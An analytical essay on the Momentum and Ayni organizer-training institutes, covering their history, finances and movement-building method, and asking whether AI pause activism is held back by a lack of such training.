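# Organizer-training institutes as incubators of climate movements, and whether AI pause activism is held back without them

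## What organizer-training institutes are, and where Momentum and Ayni came from

An organizer-training institute teaches people to recruit, lead and plan for social movements but leaves running campaigns to others. Two of the more recent ones in the United States, Momentum and the Ayni Institute, grew out of one circle of activists in the early 2010s. Momentum (unrelated to the British Labour group of the same name) trained founders of the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group whose 2018 sit-ins pushed the Green New Deal into national politics. According to *These Activists Are Training Every Movement That Matters*, VICE's 2019 profile of Momentum, the training was "pivotal" to Sunrise's rapid rise.

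AI pause activism, meaning public campaigning to halt or slow the development of the most powerful AI systems, has had its own groups since 2023. Their protests have stayed small, and most of their organizers never went through a movement school. The missing training might help explain the small protests, but the groups may instead lack money, or too few people may care enough about the issue to turn out. The comparison with Sunrise also depends on what its founders would have managed without training, since people who seek out a movement school may be the sort who would have built a movement anyway.

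### Training, coaching and incubation

Organizer-training institutes do several different jobs. They train individuals from many organizations, who attend a course and then go home and use what they like of it. They also coach existing groups, giving them continuing advice. For instance, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $264,000 for Ayni to coach criminal justice reform organizations on strategy, leadership and growth.

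An institute incubates a new movement organization by helping a small founding team design and launch it. Ayni's founder, Carlos Saavedra, calls the early work "front-loading" in *Scale & Incubate* (2025). Before going public, the team settles its vision and the rules that its local chapters will share. Saavedra has coached groups through this process for more than a decade. It is much more extensive than a weekend course for a volunteer, so evidence that one works is weak evidence that the other does.

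Mobilizing differs from organizing in a similar way. Mobilizing gets people to attend an event or to sign or give something, while organizing turns them into people who recruit and lead others. Center for the Working Poor's *The Center has had some Organizational Babies* reprints a December 2016 article in which the writer Micah Sifry complains that US advocacy groups hold perhaps 60 million email addresses and use them mostly for petitions and donations, without putting neighbors in touch. Sifry's counterexample is Progressive Maryland, a state group that held a call on two days' notice after Donald Trump's election. More than a hundred people joined, and by the end thirty had committed to host meetings in their communities.

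Cosecha, an immigrant rights group that came out of Momentum, did something similar with students that month. Its student coordinator, Thais Marques, paired each volunteer campus organizer with one of fifty coaches from the Momentum community, and by the group's count more than 100 campuses held walkouts. Marques then worried about losing the newcomers. Momentum's trainers call this the problem of absorption, meaning how to turn people drawn in by a dramatic moment into trained, continuing participants.

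The number of people trained is a poor measure of what a training body achieves. *The River and the Springs* (Nakagawa, 2026) reports that Freedom Trainers, a newer US network that teaches noncooperation with authoritarian government, trained 130,000 people in a single online session and has trained nearly half a million in under two years. Scot Nakagawa, one of its trainers, recommends the course but asks who comes to such trainings and where they go afterward.

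### How Momentum began

Saavedra came to the United States from Lima, Peru, and was undocumented. As a young activist in Massachusetts, Saavedra lobbied for in-state college tuition for undocumented students, a measure the governor vetoed in 2004. Saavedra later became a national leader of United We Dream, the immigrant youth network that pressed President Obama for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a program that defers deportation for some people brought to the country as children. After that success, Saavedra wanted to analyze the campaign and teach others how it had worked, but found few places to do so. Existing trainings were mostly closed to people outside activist networks.

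Paul Engler had gained his experience in anti-sweatshop protests and union organizing, and had started the Center for the Working Poor, an interfaith house in Los Angeles that helps low-wage workers. He thought organizers knew only their own strategy and seldom compared it with anyone else's.

VICE traces Momentum to 2013, when Engler and Saavedra got to know each other at the James Lawson Institute, a symposium on organizing strategy named after one of Martin Luther King Jr.'s disciples. They gathered a team, worked out a framework and began training in 2014. Ayni Institute's *Overview* begins in 2006, when Engler brought Ivan Marovic, a leader of the Serbian student movement Otpor, to a training for immigrant rights leaders that the young Saavedra attended. Both accounts can be right if Saavedra first came across Engler's ideas in 2006 and their partnership dates from 2013.

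Otpor, which helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000, mattered to Engler because it seemed to combine two traditions that American activists kept apart. Structure-based organizing builds lasting membership and leaders through unions or community groups, while mass protest quickly draws large crowds around dramatic events, often with little standing organization. According to Momentum's own history, Engler tried Otpor's method in 2006 with a coalition of immigrant groups and helped bring out more than 1.2 million people. That account is generous to him, since many organizations and Spanish-language radio hosts called people to that spring's marches.

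The other founders had each watched a movement grow and then stall. Max Berger came from Occupy Wall Street, which fell apart within months. Belinda Rodriguez came from the campaigns to make universities and other institutions sell their fossil fuel holdings, so climate activists were involved in Momentum from the start, before Sunrise existed.

The institute stayed small for years. A 2015 grant from the Cultures of Resistance Network's *Movement Mastery* program paid for one full-time coordinator to take the curriculum to more states. Momentum hired its first executive director, Lissy Romanow, in January 2017. By the summer of 2019 it had seven staff around the country and no office, and had trained more than 1,500 young activists in at least 30 states, or about 300 people a year. Any change Momentum made to American protest came through a small number of leaders who went on to train others.

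### The retreat

Momentum's main product was a three-day residential course. A VICE reporter visited one in August 2019 on a farm about 100 miles north of Manhattan, where about two dozen activists shared the cooking and argued about strategy in small groups. Many already belonged to an organization, such as the online campaign group MoveOn or state groups in Florida, Georgia and Iowa that organize students, workers and local residents.

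The training consisted of modules. Stephen Brackett, the lead singer of the band Flobots and an early participant, wrote one called "Why Did We Stop Singing?", in which activists write new protest lyrics to a familiar tune. He wanted to "make actions suck less". Sunrise later became known for its singing.

Momentum charged tuition and gave financial help to people who could not pay. Romanow spent a week or two of each month on the road and slept on people's couches to leave more money for the trainings. Saavedra and Engler complained that donors were more willing to fund organizations than to fund organizer training.

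Open Philanthropy's *Ayni Institute — Movement Ecology Training* set out the reasons for a $110,000 grant in March 2016. The grantmaker's program officer, Chloe Cockburn, had attended an Ayni training and was impressed by it. But the first risk listed was that much would depend on who took part, and that the best participants would be hard to identify. If so, a graduate's success partly reflects how participants were chosen, not just the training.

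Trainers and movement leaders also overlapped. Emily Mayer, who was teaching at the farm, had co-founded IfNotNow, a Jewish group opposed to Israel's occupation of Palestinian land. Seth Woody, a former member of Momentum's core team, was Sunrise's Iowa director. This overlap was an efficient way for a small institute to spread ideas, but it makes Momentum's influence on Sunrise hard to separate from Sunrise's own work.

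### Ayni, the "institute of institutes"

Ayni takes its name from a Quechua word for reciprocity. *Ayni Institute & Momentum*, by Engler, Lasoff and Lapidous, uses Ayni's own phrase, "institute of institutes", to describe it. Ayni gathers people around a new idea, helps them build a training on it and in some cases sets them up as a separate project. Momentum was one such project. Open Philanthropy's *Ayni Institute — Momentum Training* records a $40,000 grant to Ayni in July 2016 to hold a Momentum training for Black organizers. Momentum received its own federal tax exemption in 2018, and Good Ventures' *Momentum — Criminal Justice Reform Trainings (2019)* lists a $25,000 grant made directly to Momentum in October 2019 for a similar purpose.

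Sources give different dates for Ayni's founding because they count from different events. Ayni's own history describes a "founding training" in 2012, a course on the psychology of organizing. *Carlos Saavedra*, a short biography from Waging Nonviolence, dates the founding to 2013. Saavedra (2024), in *Reflecting on 2024 and Looking Ahead*, also counts from 2013, marking the institute's 11th anniversary. The legal entity dates from 2016, according to the nonprofit database Intellispect. So 2013 is the best single date.

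Ayni now teaches a wider range of subjects than Momentum. In 2024 it opened a training center in Revere, Massachusetts, near Boston, which it runs with a neighborhood group. Its 2025 program included a three-day course on the ebbs and flows of leadership and a week on movement strategy. In *We Built New Trainings for the Times We're Living In*, Saavedra (2025) announced five trainings and two new workshops for 2026. Marovic would lead three days on how to design a winning campaign. Much of the rest is about stamina, covering leadership in turbulent times, the "seasons" of a leader's life, navigating transitions and managing stress.

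Ayni's closest offering to incubation is the Organizational and Project Design Lab, a six-week online program starting in March 2026 that covers inventing new projects and expanding ones that work. Ayni opened it to participants anywhere and promised to consider applications first come, first served, so an AI pause group could have applied as easily as anyone else.

### Money and present state

Both institutes are small charities. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from their US tax returns, which ProPublica's *Momentum Community* and Grantable's *Ayni Institute Inc* reproduce.

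| Year | Momentum revenue | Momentum spending | Ayni revenue | Ayni spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 516 | 397 | – | – |
| 2019 | 637 | 577 | 787 | 469 |
| 2020 | 1,477 | 653 | 882 | 1,044 |
| 2021 | 742 | 733 | 1,230 | 1,011 |
| 2022 | 1,389 | 1,229 | 1,340 | 713 |
| 2023 | 1,981 | 1,506 | 2,142 | 848 |
| 2024 | 1,401 | 1,625 | 1,363 | 958 |
| 2025 | – | – | 2,245 | 1,381 |

About $1.35 million of Ayni's spending across 2020 and 2021 was grants to other groups, so its totals for those years overstate what it spent on its own work. Momentum's whole budget in 2018, the year of Sunrise's sit-ins, was under $400,000. Whatever Momentum contributed to Sunrise, it did so cheaply, and a lack of money alone would not stop someone from setting up a similar school for another cause.

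Momentum depends on donations. Fees from participants and clients fell from a quarter of its revenue in 2019 to 2.5% in 2024. Granted AI's *Momentum Community* lists $550,000 from the Ford Foundation for the four years to August 2025, and $100,000 a year from the Heising-Simons Foundation from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy gave Ayni six grants totaling $1,244,000, all under criminal justice reform. Open Philanthropy also has a program on risks from advanced AI, so at least one funder of AI safety work has known these institutes well since 2016.

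It is unclear whether Momentum still trains people and incubates groups in 2026. Its latest tax return covers 2024, when revenue fell by 29% and it ran a deficit of about $224,000. Its two directors, Amanda Saich and Delaine Powerful, were each paid about $82,000. Other salaries fell by a third from the year before, to $418,000, enough for about five more people at the directors' rate. Its reserves of nearly $1.5 million would have covered eleven months of spending at the 2024 rate. Civic Intelligence, a database of nonprofit filings, has a June 2025 return from Momentum Action, a small political organization in the same California city. Momentum was evidently still operating in 2024, but these filings don't show whether it trained anyone in 2026. Returns are also published late, so the lack of one for 2025 is little evidence that Momentum has closed.

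Ayni took in $2.2 million in 2025, held $4.6 million in assets at the end of that year and had a full calendar for 2026. Saavedra still runs it, on a salary of $65,000, and Engler is its unpaid vice president. Saavedra's October 2025 announcement named seven staff members.

### Other training bodies and their politics

Momentum and Ayni followed a long American tradition of organizer training. The Highlander school in Tennessee, founded in 1932, taught labor and then civil rights activists, and Saul Alinsky's Industrial Areas Foundation has trained community organizers since 1940. Among groups active today, re:power scheduled a free online session for November 2026 on whether and how organizers should use AI, and the Leading Change Network connects organizers in many countries who draw on the teaching of Marshall Ganz, a veteran of the United Farm Workers.

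Most of these institutes are openly progressive. In 2020 the Ford Foundation described Momentum's purpose as equipping "progressive organizers", and Momentum's founders came from Occupy, immigrant rights and climate campaigns. RoadMap, a consultancy that supports movement groups, introduces its 2026 Movement Strengthening Initiative by warning of a decades-long right-wing project. An AI pause group that also wants conservatives at its protests would find much of this teaching useful, but would find it awkward to be associated with some of the people involved.

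## How the Momentum method is supposed to work

Momentum's founders are on the left, but they think any cause could use the method they teach. In an interview with Michael Busch, Mark Engler, a writer and Paul Engler's brother, compared it to a model of guerrilla warfare, which both left-wing and right-wing groups have used. One of his examples of direct action outside the left was Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion group.

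The brothers set out the method in *This Is an Uprising* (2016; expanded edition, January 2026). Momentum also gave trainees a participant guide, and Ayni has put extracts online. Paul Engler and Saavedra recorded nine training videos, which drew only about 8,700 views in a decade. Even so, the British climate group Extinction Rebellion adopted the method wholesale, according to *Movement power*, a series of articles in The Ecologist that summarizes the videos.

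### Slow organizations and short-lived crowds

In structure-based organizing, an organizer holds one-on-one meetings, looks for people whom others already follow, and may spend a year training them before a campaign begins. Turnout is then predictable, because the organizer calls ten committee leaders, each of them calls ten members, and everyone who comes is already known to the group. But Engler estimates in *Need More People Power in Times of Crisis?* (2024) that each lead organizer can mentor only one or two dozen people, so such a group grows slowly.

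Mass protest has no such limit. Engler had been patiently building local meetings when the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle made the front pages, and hundreds of people came to the next meeting. Saavedra was used to immigrant rights protests of about 200 people until the marches of 2006 drew hundreds of thousands. But such crowds disperse. Millions marched against the Iraq War in 2003, and Engler thinks the organizers had no way to keep them involved.

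The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since about 2010, according to an article in Waging Nonviolence (2025), which cites the journalist Vincent Bevins on the mostly spontaneous protests of that decade. Weak organization may be only one of several possible causes, including violence at the edges of movements and dictators who have learned how to respond.

YES! Magazine's *25 Years Later* describes how organizers in Saul Alinsky's tradition have long dismissed outbreaks of protest as short-lived. But in the 1970s, the social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that building organizations drains energy from the disruption that wins concessions. In her undergraduate thesis, *The Sunrise Movement's Hybrid Organizing*, Sarah Lasoff (2020) contrasts this view with the work of the sociologist Aldon Morris, who found that churches, Black colleges and established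 civil rights groups had made the sit-ins of the early 1960s possible.

In Momentum's hybrid model, a small trained organization sets off protests and then keeps the people who come to them. William Lawrence, a co-founder of Sunrise, told Lasoff that the theory is at its core a theory of mass protest, with structure added to make the protests more effective. Someone who wanted to build a durable tenants' union would need a different course.

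### The cycle

The participant guide, which Ayni Institute's *Doing the work* reproduces in part, describes a cycle of escalation, absorption and preparation.

Escalation means taking an action that involves more disruption and more sacrifice than the last. Disruption gets attention, and sacrifice gives the protesters moral authority. The guide's example is the 1965 march across the Edmund Pettus Bridge in Selma, Alabama, where police attacked civil rights marchers and people across the country had to decide what they thought of the attack.

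An action that catches on in this way becomes a trigger event, which suddenly draws many people to a cause. Other trigger events, such as an industrial accident or a police killing, come from outside the movement. A surge may follow, which the Englers call a "moment of the whirlwind". The phrase comes from Nicholas von Hoffman, who worked for Alinsky in Chicago. In 1961 von Hoffman reluctantly agreed to host some of the Freedom Riders, who had been beaten by white mobs while riding buses through the South to challenge segregation. An hour before the event he was close to despair, but people then filled the gymnasium, the stairs and the sidewalk outside. That night he told Alinsky they should drop their existing plans and work with the movement.

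In Waging Nonviolence, the brothers define momentum as the number of active supporters multiplied by how often they mobilize. By this definition, 1,000 people who turn out twice a month generate as much momentum as 2,000 who turn out once. A whirlwind usually needs several triggers close together. In the Netherlands in 2023, climate activists repeatedly blocked a highway in The Hague over fossil fuel subsidies. Police raided activists' homes and later used water cannon on the crowds, and each time more people joined the protests. New studies also kept raising the estimated size of the subsidies. After a month of daily protests, polls found that 70% of the Dutch favored phasing them out. The studies may account for part of that support, since they would have made news without a blockade.

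Absorption comes next, and Saavedra learned its importance by failing at it. A small group called an action, 400 students came, and the organizers had no plan for them afterward. Another time, a rival organization recruited the people Saavedra's group had stirred up. By 2010 the immigrant youth movement had improved at this. An activist went on Spanish-language television in a T-shirt showing a number to text, and 5,000 people sent a message, which gave organizers their phone numbers. Someone who texted might then attend a protest, go to a training, volunteer and eventually join the leadership.

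The same approach can work for unions. In a review of the book for Common Dreams (2016), the veteran trainer George Lakey pointed to its example of John L. Lewis. Lewis, the mine workers' leader, used a surge of unrest in the 1930s to organize new unions. Lakey thought some people in Occupy had seen a similar chance, but that the movement's culture prevented them from taking it.

Preparation is the quiet part of the cycle, when the movement trains its recruits and plans the next action. Recruits are taught about this lull in advance because people who expect it should be less likely to quit. The activist Bill Moyer observed that a movement's takeoff usually leads to a "perception of failure", because its demands are still unmet and participants lose heart, often just when they are close to their largest gains.

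The movement repeats the cycle to build active popular support. A passive supporter agrees with the cause, while an active one votes on it, gives money, argues with relatives or joins a protest. The theory is that governments and companies rely on the cooperation of "pillars of support", the activists' term for institutions such as the police, the media and the churches. If enough people inside these institutions stop cooperating, those in charge have to give way.

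The Ecologist reports that in the videos, Engler bases his estimate of how many people are enough on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied about 300 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. None failed once 3.5% of the population, which in the United States would be more than 11 million people, took an active and sustained part. But those campaigns mostly sought to bring down a government or expel an occupier, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people it takes to change one policy in a democracy.

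Because the audience is the public, the method favors demands that people grasp at once. The guide calls these symbolic demands and contrasts them with instrumental demands, which bring concrete benefits, such as a change to a budget line, but excite few people. Gandhi, for example, targeted Britain's salt tax, which mattered little to British finances but affected every Indian household. A demand can also be both, like the demand to stop the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which came to stand for the whole fossil fuel economy.

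### Why the method accepts polarization

Momentum uses "polarization" to mean forcing people to choose a side. The guide warns trainees that as their movement grows, the opposition will grow too. When the Montgomery bus boycott began, recruits rushed to join the White Citizens' Councils, which defended segregation.

Mark and Paul Engler give several reasons for accepting this in *Why Protests Work, Even When Not Everybody Likes Them* (2024). A lack of open conflict often means that politicians are avoiding an issue, so keeping the peace leaves things as they are. Organizers also can't have only the good effects, because the same protest attracts some people and repels others. And a movement wins by shifting each group one step, from neutral to sympathetic or from sympathetic to active, and by making opponents less determined, so it doesn't have to convert them.

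Momentum's trainers picture this as a "spectrum of support", which the videos divide into nine bands from the movement itself to its core opponents. Union organizers similarly grade workers from one, for a strong leader, to five, for someone firmly on the boss's side. They try to turn threes into twos and spend little time on the fives.

Engler and Saavedra suggested in the videos that an action is still a gain if it turns some neutral people into supporters and others into opponents. By that standard, almost any protest that gets noticed is a success. In 2024 the Engler brothers used a better test, requiring that the supporters gained outweigh the opponents gained. They advise organizers to check this with polls and focus groups, or at least by talking to people outside their own circles.

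### Frontloading and movement DNA

The founders of a fast-growing movement can't approve every decision, so they make the important ones before the launch, during frontloading. These decisions form the movement's "DNA", a short set of principles and practices that lets local groups act on their own yet stay recognizably part of one movement.

According to The Ecologist, the founders need a story in words that most people understand, which they can test with focus groups, and a name and symbol that anyone can wear. They need principles, including nonviolence, but only a few, because each one restricts what members can do. They also design a team structure, a training program and a standard type of protest that local teams can copy.

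The most important part is the grand strategy, which has four levels: a final objective, the phases that lead to it, the campaigns within each phase, and the tactics within each campaign. Founders fix the objective and the phases. Local groups choose their own campaigns and tactics, and members join whichever they like. Anyone who rejects the DNA is free to start another organization. Engler and Saavedra think it healthy for a cause to have several groups with different designs, so that the better ones survive.

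Much of this came from Otpor, the Serbian student movement. Progress Pond's *This Is An Uprising*, a blog post that quotes the book at length, describes how Otpor rotated its spokespeople so that no one became a celebrity and kept its goal broad enough for people of different politics to share. Otpor planned to move from individual acts of defiance to a united opposition, then an election, then a general strike if Milošević refused to accept the result. The Englers concluded from Otpor that groups without a hierarchy need stronger rules than groups with one.

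Otpor's success is less clearly due to the method than this suggests. LSE's *The history of Serbia's youth protests illustrates the importance of learning* points out that students had been protesting against Milošević for nearly a decade. Thousands demonstrated in 1991, others occupied university buildings in 1992, and a campaign over rigged local elections that began in 1996 lasted almost four months. Otpor's founders had time to learn from these failures, but Milošević had also become unpopular over those years. Mark Engler acknowledges that Otpor had allies in civil society too.

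### Mass training

Local groups can follow the DNA only if their members know it, and they learn it in mass training. A mass training lasts a day or more and teaches newcomers the movement's story, strategy, structure and culture, so that they can start a team of their own. Engler distinguishes this from the short briefing that protesters often get before an action, which covers how the day will go and what to do if police arrest them.

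Otpor typically trained seven or eight people at a time, for three hours on each of five evenings. At the end the recruits planned and carried out a small protest, and only then became members. Ivan Marovic trained the first 150 people himself and then stopped, because those 150 had become trainers. Saavedra says that Otpor trained between 40,000 and 70,000 people. At seven or eight to a group, that is between 5,000 and 10,000 courses. If the first 150 had led all of them, each would have run between 33 and 67 courses, which would have been hard but possible over two years. So Otpor needed many trainers, but it didn't need many successive rounds of training to produce them.

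Dani Moscovitch, a co-founder of the Jewish group IfNotNow, was on the road 20 to 25 days a month leading trainings before she copied the system. She once crashed her car from tiredness, left it and took a bus to the next session. Her team then wrote the course down and taught volunteers to lead it. More than 300 of them eventually ran one- and two-day trainings in 14 cities, and Moscovitch went two years without attending an introductory session.

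The training is partly meant to affect people emotionally. Participants leave their routines, meet strangers and tell personal stories, a practice the trainers took partly from Marshall Ganz. In the immigrant youth movement, people talked about deportations in their families and often cried. Engler thinks a group in this emotional state can change people faster than one-on-one mentoring can.

Mass training also has an American history largely separate from Otpor. *Change Agent*, a critical history of the nonviolence theorist Gene Sharp, traces it to the Movement for a New Society, a network that Lakey founded and that trained antinuclear and other activists in the 1970s and 1980s. Its alumni and trainees later trained people for the Seattle protests, the movement against the Iraq War and Occupy. Those are three of the movements whose collapse the Englers set out to explain, so training of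 some kind was not enough to prevent it. The Englers can reply that these activists learned how to take part in protests but not how to keep a movement going.

### An invented example

Saavedra says in the videos that a movement "can expand as quickly as you can train the trainers". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each training takes four trainers and 50 newcomers, one graduate in ten becomes a trainer, and all trainers keep working.

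A group with 20 trainers when a trigger event happens can run five trainings at once and reach 250 people. Of these, 25 become trainers, so the group has 45 and can run 11 trainings for 550 people. After that round it has 100 trainers, who can run 25 trainings for 1,250 people. The three rounds reach 2,050 people in total.

A group with four trainers can run only one training at first, so it reaches 50 people, then 100, then 200, for a total of 350. If 2,000 people signed up after the event, the larger group could train all of them, while the smaller group could train fewer than one in five.

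The one-in-ten rate is a guess, so the table also shows other rates. A training needs a full team of four, so leftover trainers sit out the round.

| Graduates who become trainers | People trained in three rounds, starting with 20 trainers | Starting with 4 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 150 |
| 1 in 20 | 1,300 | 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 2,050 | 350 |
| 1 in 5 | 4,100 | 750 |

The larger group trains at least five times as many people at every rate because it starts with five times as many trainers. Doubling the rate from one in 20 to one in 10 raises its total by only about 60%. Over a short surge, the number of trainers at the start matters more than how well the group finds new ones.

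Over a longer period the rate matters more. If r is the share of graduates who become trainers, the number of trainers is multiplied by about 1 + 12.5r each round, which is 2.25 when r is one in ten. At that rate the group with four trainers would pass 2,050 people in its sixth round. If each round takes two weeks, that would be in the third month, when many of those who signed up would have lost interest.

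Two weeks per round is also optimistic, since IfNotNow's schedule for a training began six to eight weeks beforehand. At seven weeks a round, three rounds would take almost five months. A group can shorten that time by booking rooms and dates before it knows whether it will need them, which is another reason to begin before the trigger event.

### What has to go right

The method assumes that a trigger event will come. If none does, a group that trained for the surge has wasted much of its effort. Many political analysts think mass upheavals are rare, unpredictable and impossible to engineer, a view that The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* contrasts with that of civil resistance scholars.

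The Englers answer that surges are more common than people think and that activists can help cause them. The organizers of the Freedom Rides set out to create a crisis, counting on segregationists to react violently. Engler and Saavedra advise staging many small actions, since no one can tell which will take off. But the brothers' examples are mostly protests that took off, so they don't show how often well-planned protests do. In their own account of Chicago, local leaders called a rally after a lynching in Mississippi, a few years before the Freedom Rides, and von Hoffman was the only person who came. The brothers also describe a whirlwind as a rare and lucky combination of opportunity and good organizing.

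Graduates also have to stay in the movement. A weekend of songs and shared stories can produce enthusiasm that is gone by the next month, and Moscovitch saw something like this at IfNotNow, where people left with a vision for the next five years but no idea what to do in the next few weeks. The remedy was to have them join a team and commit to a task before they went home, and then to give the team a coach. Engler cites a common rule of thumb that people learn 70% by doing, 20% from others and only 10% from formal instruction. If that is even roughly right, most of the benefit depends on what happens after the training, and a school that offers only a course provides the smallest part. As evidence for the trainings, Engler reports that some people called them a turning point in their lives, but they said this as the trainings ended, when they were most likely to say it.

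Mistakes can also pass from one round of trainers to the next. By the third round of the invented example, most trainers have learned from people who were newcomers a few weeks earlier. Engler and Saavedra concede much of this, and they tell founders to protect the DNA for as long as possible, knowing that others will eventually distort it. IfNotNow tried to slow the distortion by making every trainer rehearse a module three times in front of a coach. It also ran a strategy course for its leading members in seven cities. These precautions take time, so a group gives up some speed to keep its quality. They also preserve whatever the founders got wrong, which Sunrise's organizers later complained about.

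Finally, polarization has to help the movement. A protest may repel more people than it attracts, or its tactics may be so unpopular that no one discusses the cause. Fringe groups can harm a whole movement in these ways, especially when the public sees them as violent. The Englers accept this risk, and in *How to Make Sure Your Disruptive Protest Helps Your Cause* (2024) they explain how to reduce it.

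The brothers think the demand matters most, because people who sympathize with it may forgive tactics they dislike. They think protesters' sacrifice should match the disruption they cause. One person lying on a highway can hold up traffic for miles while sacrificing little, and this sort of protest is the most likely to backfire. Protesters also have to make their reasons obvious. The brothers criticize climate activists who interrupted a Broadway performance of an Ibsen play. The director and cast meant the play as a comment on the climate crisis, so the audience was unsure whether the protest was part of the show.

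This is sensible advice, but much of it is easier to apply in hindsight. The brothers note that many Americans in the 1960s thought the lunch counter sit-ins were hurting the civil rights cause. If the public can be wrong about that, a bad poll doesn't prove that a protest has failed. Organizers who want to carry on can therefore always tell themselves that history will vindicate them.

### Movement Ecology

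The gains from a successful whirlwind may not last. In Egypt in 2011, small groups of activists set off the uprising that brought down President Hosni Mubarak, which the much larger Muslim Brotherhood had not managed to do. But the Brotherhood had members and offices across the country, and it became the dominant party after the revolution until the army took power. Mark Engler told Busch that the case shows what mass protest can do and where it needs help from other kinds of organizing.

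Ayni teaches this wider view in a separate course, Movement Ecology. The course sorts activists by their theory of change, or belief about what causes society to change. Some try to change existing institutions, some build alternatives such as cooperatives, and some concentrate on changing individuals. Those trying to change institutions include structure-based organizers, mass protesters and people who work the "inside game" of lobbying and litigation. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Social Movement Ecology*, based on what its staff learned from Ayni, counts these three approaches separately, which makes five theories in total, and says all five are necessary.

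Engler uses police reform as an example of how they fit together. The American Civil Liberties Union had published detailed proposals for years, and politicians had mostly ignored them. Black Lives Matter protests then made police killings a national issue, which created a demand for reform that the ACLU's lawyers could not have created themselves. Officials who needed to respond turned to ideas that others had already developed, such as body cameras.

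The course is mainly meant to reduce quarrels. Saavedra wrote in 2025 that movements fragment when each group believes its own way is the only one. Open Philanthropy funded the 2016 training for a similar reason. Its program officer thought that criminal justice reformers lacked a shared language and coordinated too little. The framework helps describe a movement that already has several kinds of groups. It is less useful to a small movement that can fund only one kind of work, because it lists five necessary approaches without ranking which to fund first.

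## Money, trained organizers or public demand: what theory predicts

A funder who wants to help a small movement first has to work out why it is small. The movement may have too little money for staff, rooms and advertising. It may have too few people who know how to recruit others and keep them involved. Or the public may not care enough about the issue, in which case neither money nor training would do much good.

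If money limits a movement's growth, its groups should grow soon after receiving large grants and shrink when the grants end. If trained organizers are the limit, well-funded groups without them should stall, while poor groups that have them should grow. If public demand is the limit, groups working on the same issue should all stay small, whatever their budgets and skills, until something makes the public care more.

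### Money

In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) argued that a movement's growth depends on whether anyone gathers money and labor for it. They assumed that every society has enough discontent for a movement, provided that someone organizes it well and some established elite group backs it. Until the 1970s, most American sociologists had explained movements by grievances. In their account, people became discontented, came to share a belief about the cause, and then acted together. McCarthy and Zald doubted this because several studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they protested.

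One of their examples is Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Older people needed help with medical bills, but they didn't organize themselves. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, organized them, and only after the bill had reached Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that older people weren't complaining.

McCarthy and Zald's theory starts from a problem described by the economist Mancur Olson. If a movement wins, everyone it represents benefits, including people who didn't take part, so most people have a reason to leave the work to others. An organization can change this by making it easier to take part or by offering something in return, such as a career.

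McCarthy and Zald also distinguished a movement's adherents, who agree with its goals, from the constituents of its organizations, who give time or money. Constituents who don't expect to benefit directly are "conscience constituents", like the white northerners who supported the southern civil rights movement. The theory predicts that the more spare money and time such sympathizers have, the more organizations will form around a cause, even if the people it would help are poor. McCarthy and Zald thought this partly explained why so many new groups appeared in the United States in the 1960s, when donations from individuals, churches, foundations and government rose. The timing fits, but unrest also increased in the 1960s, and some donors were probably responding to protests that had already begun.

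In *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a reading list for a University of Wisconsin sociology course, Pamela Oliver judges some of McCarthy and Zald's hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. Their paper is also less about money than its reputation suggests. They counted labor, facilities and legitimacy as resources too, so by their definition a movement that lacks organizers lacks resources. They also noted that similar organizations differ greatly in how well they turn resources into action.

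Edwards and McCarthy (2007), in *Resources and Social Movement Mobilization*, distinguished five kinds of resources: material resources such as money and offices, human resources such as labor and skill, organizations and networks, practical know-how, and legitimacy. A group may have plenty of one and little of another. A training institute mostly supplies skill and know-how, and its graduates may also gain a network.

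Cress and Snow (1996), in *Mobilization at the Margins*, wrote that scholars had assumed for more than two decades that resources determine what happens to movement organizations, but had seldom tested this. They did fieldwork with 15 organizations of homeless people, paying particular attention to outside benefactors.

### Trained organizers

Aldon Morris, who traced the sit-ins of the early 1960s to existing organizations, argues more generally that activists produce mass protest by working through a well-developed "indigenous base" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement*, 2023). This base consists of the institutions, leaders, communication networks, money, organized people, music and oratory that an oppressed group already has. According to notes on Morris's book from the University of Wisconsin (2014), local movements funded themselves, while the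 central office of Martin Luther King Jr.'s Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) depended on national fundraising, mostly from Black churches in the North. Organized communities could raise money, so a movement's funds may be partly a result of its organizing.

Morris also described "movement halfway houses", which have no mass membership but supply activists with skills, tactical knowledge, media contacts and workshops. One of his examples was the Highlander school, which hosted hundreds of civil rights activists, including King. The term also fits Momentum well.

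Highlander's best-known student was Rosa Parks, who attended a two-week workshop there four months before she refused to give up her seat on a Montgomery bus. The roughly 50,000 Black residents who then boycotted the buses had not been to Highlander. Even for Parks, the workshop's effect is hard to determine, as Slate (2022) shows in *The Answers Come from The People*. She had already been an activist for more than a decade, and when participants shared their plans at the end of the course, she doubted that Montgomery was ready for a major protest. Parks later said that Highlander had shown her for the first time in her adult life that people of different races could live together in harmony, and that she gained strength there to carry on. But Myles Horton, the school's main founder, recalled that she never mentioned any fact she had learned. Slate thinks the school would have affected her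 activism very little without her earlier experience.

Nashville is a better case for training. From the late 1950s James Lawson, namesake of the institute where Saavedra and Engler met, taught students nonviolent protest in workshops in the city. The sociologist Larry Isaac and several co-authors call workshops like these "social movement schools". According to a summary from Hamilton College, where one of the co-authors teaches, they argue that these schools change activists' emotions and beliefs, often through group exercises, and develop new tactics.

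*How Movements (Sometimes) Move* (Isaac, Cornfield and Dickerson, 2024) compares Nashville to a military base. Lawson's workshops trained a small cadre of committed activists who could organize others. These activists practiced by protesting against segregated businesses in Nashville, with support from the city's colleges and adult Black community. They then traveled to campaigns elsewhere, often because those campaigns were faltering or had asked for help. They helped found the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), taught nonviolence in Birmingham, and kept the Freedom Rides going when they might have ended. Their protests in Nashville had desegregated downtown public accommodations by 1962, two years before the Civil Rights Act (Cornfield, 2021, *Making of a Movement*).

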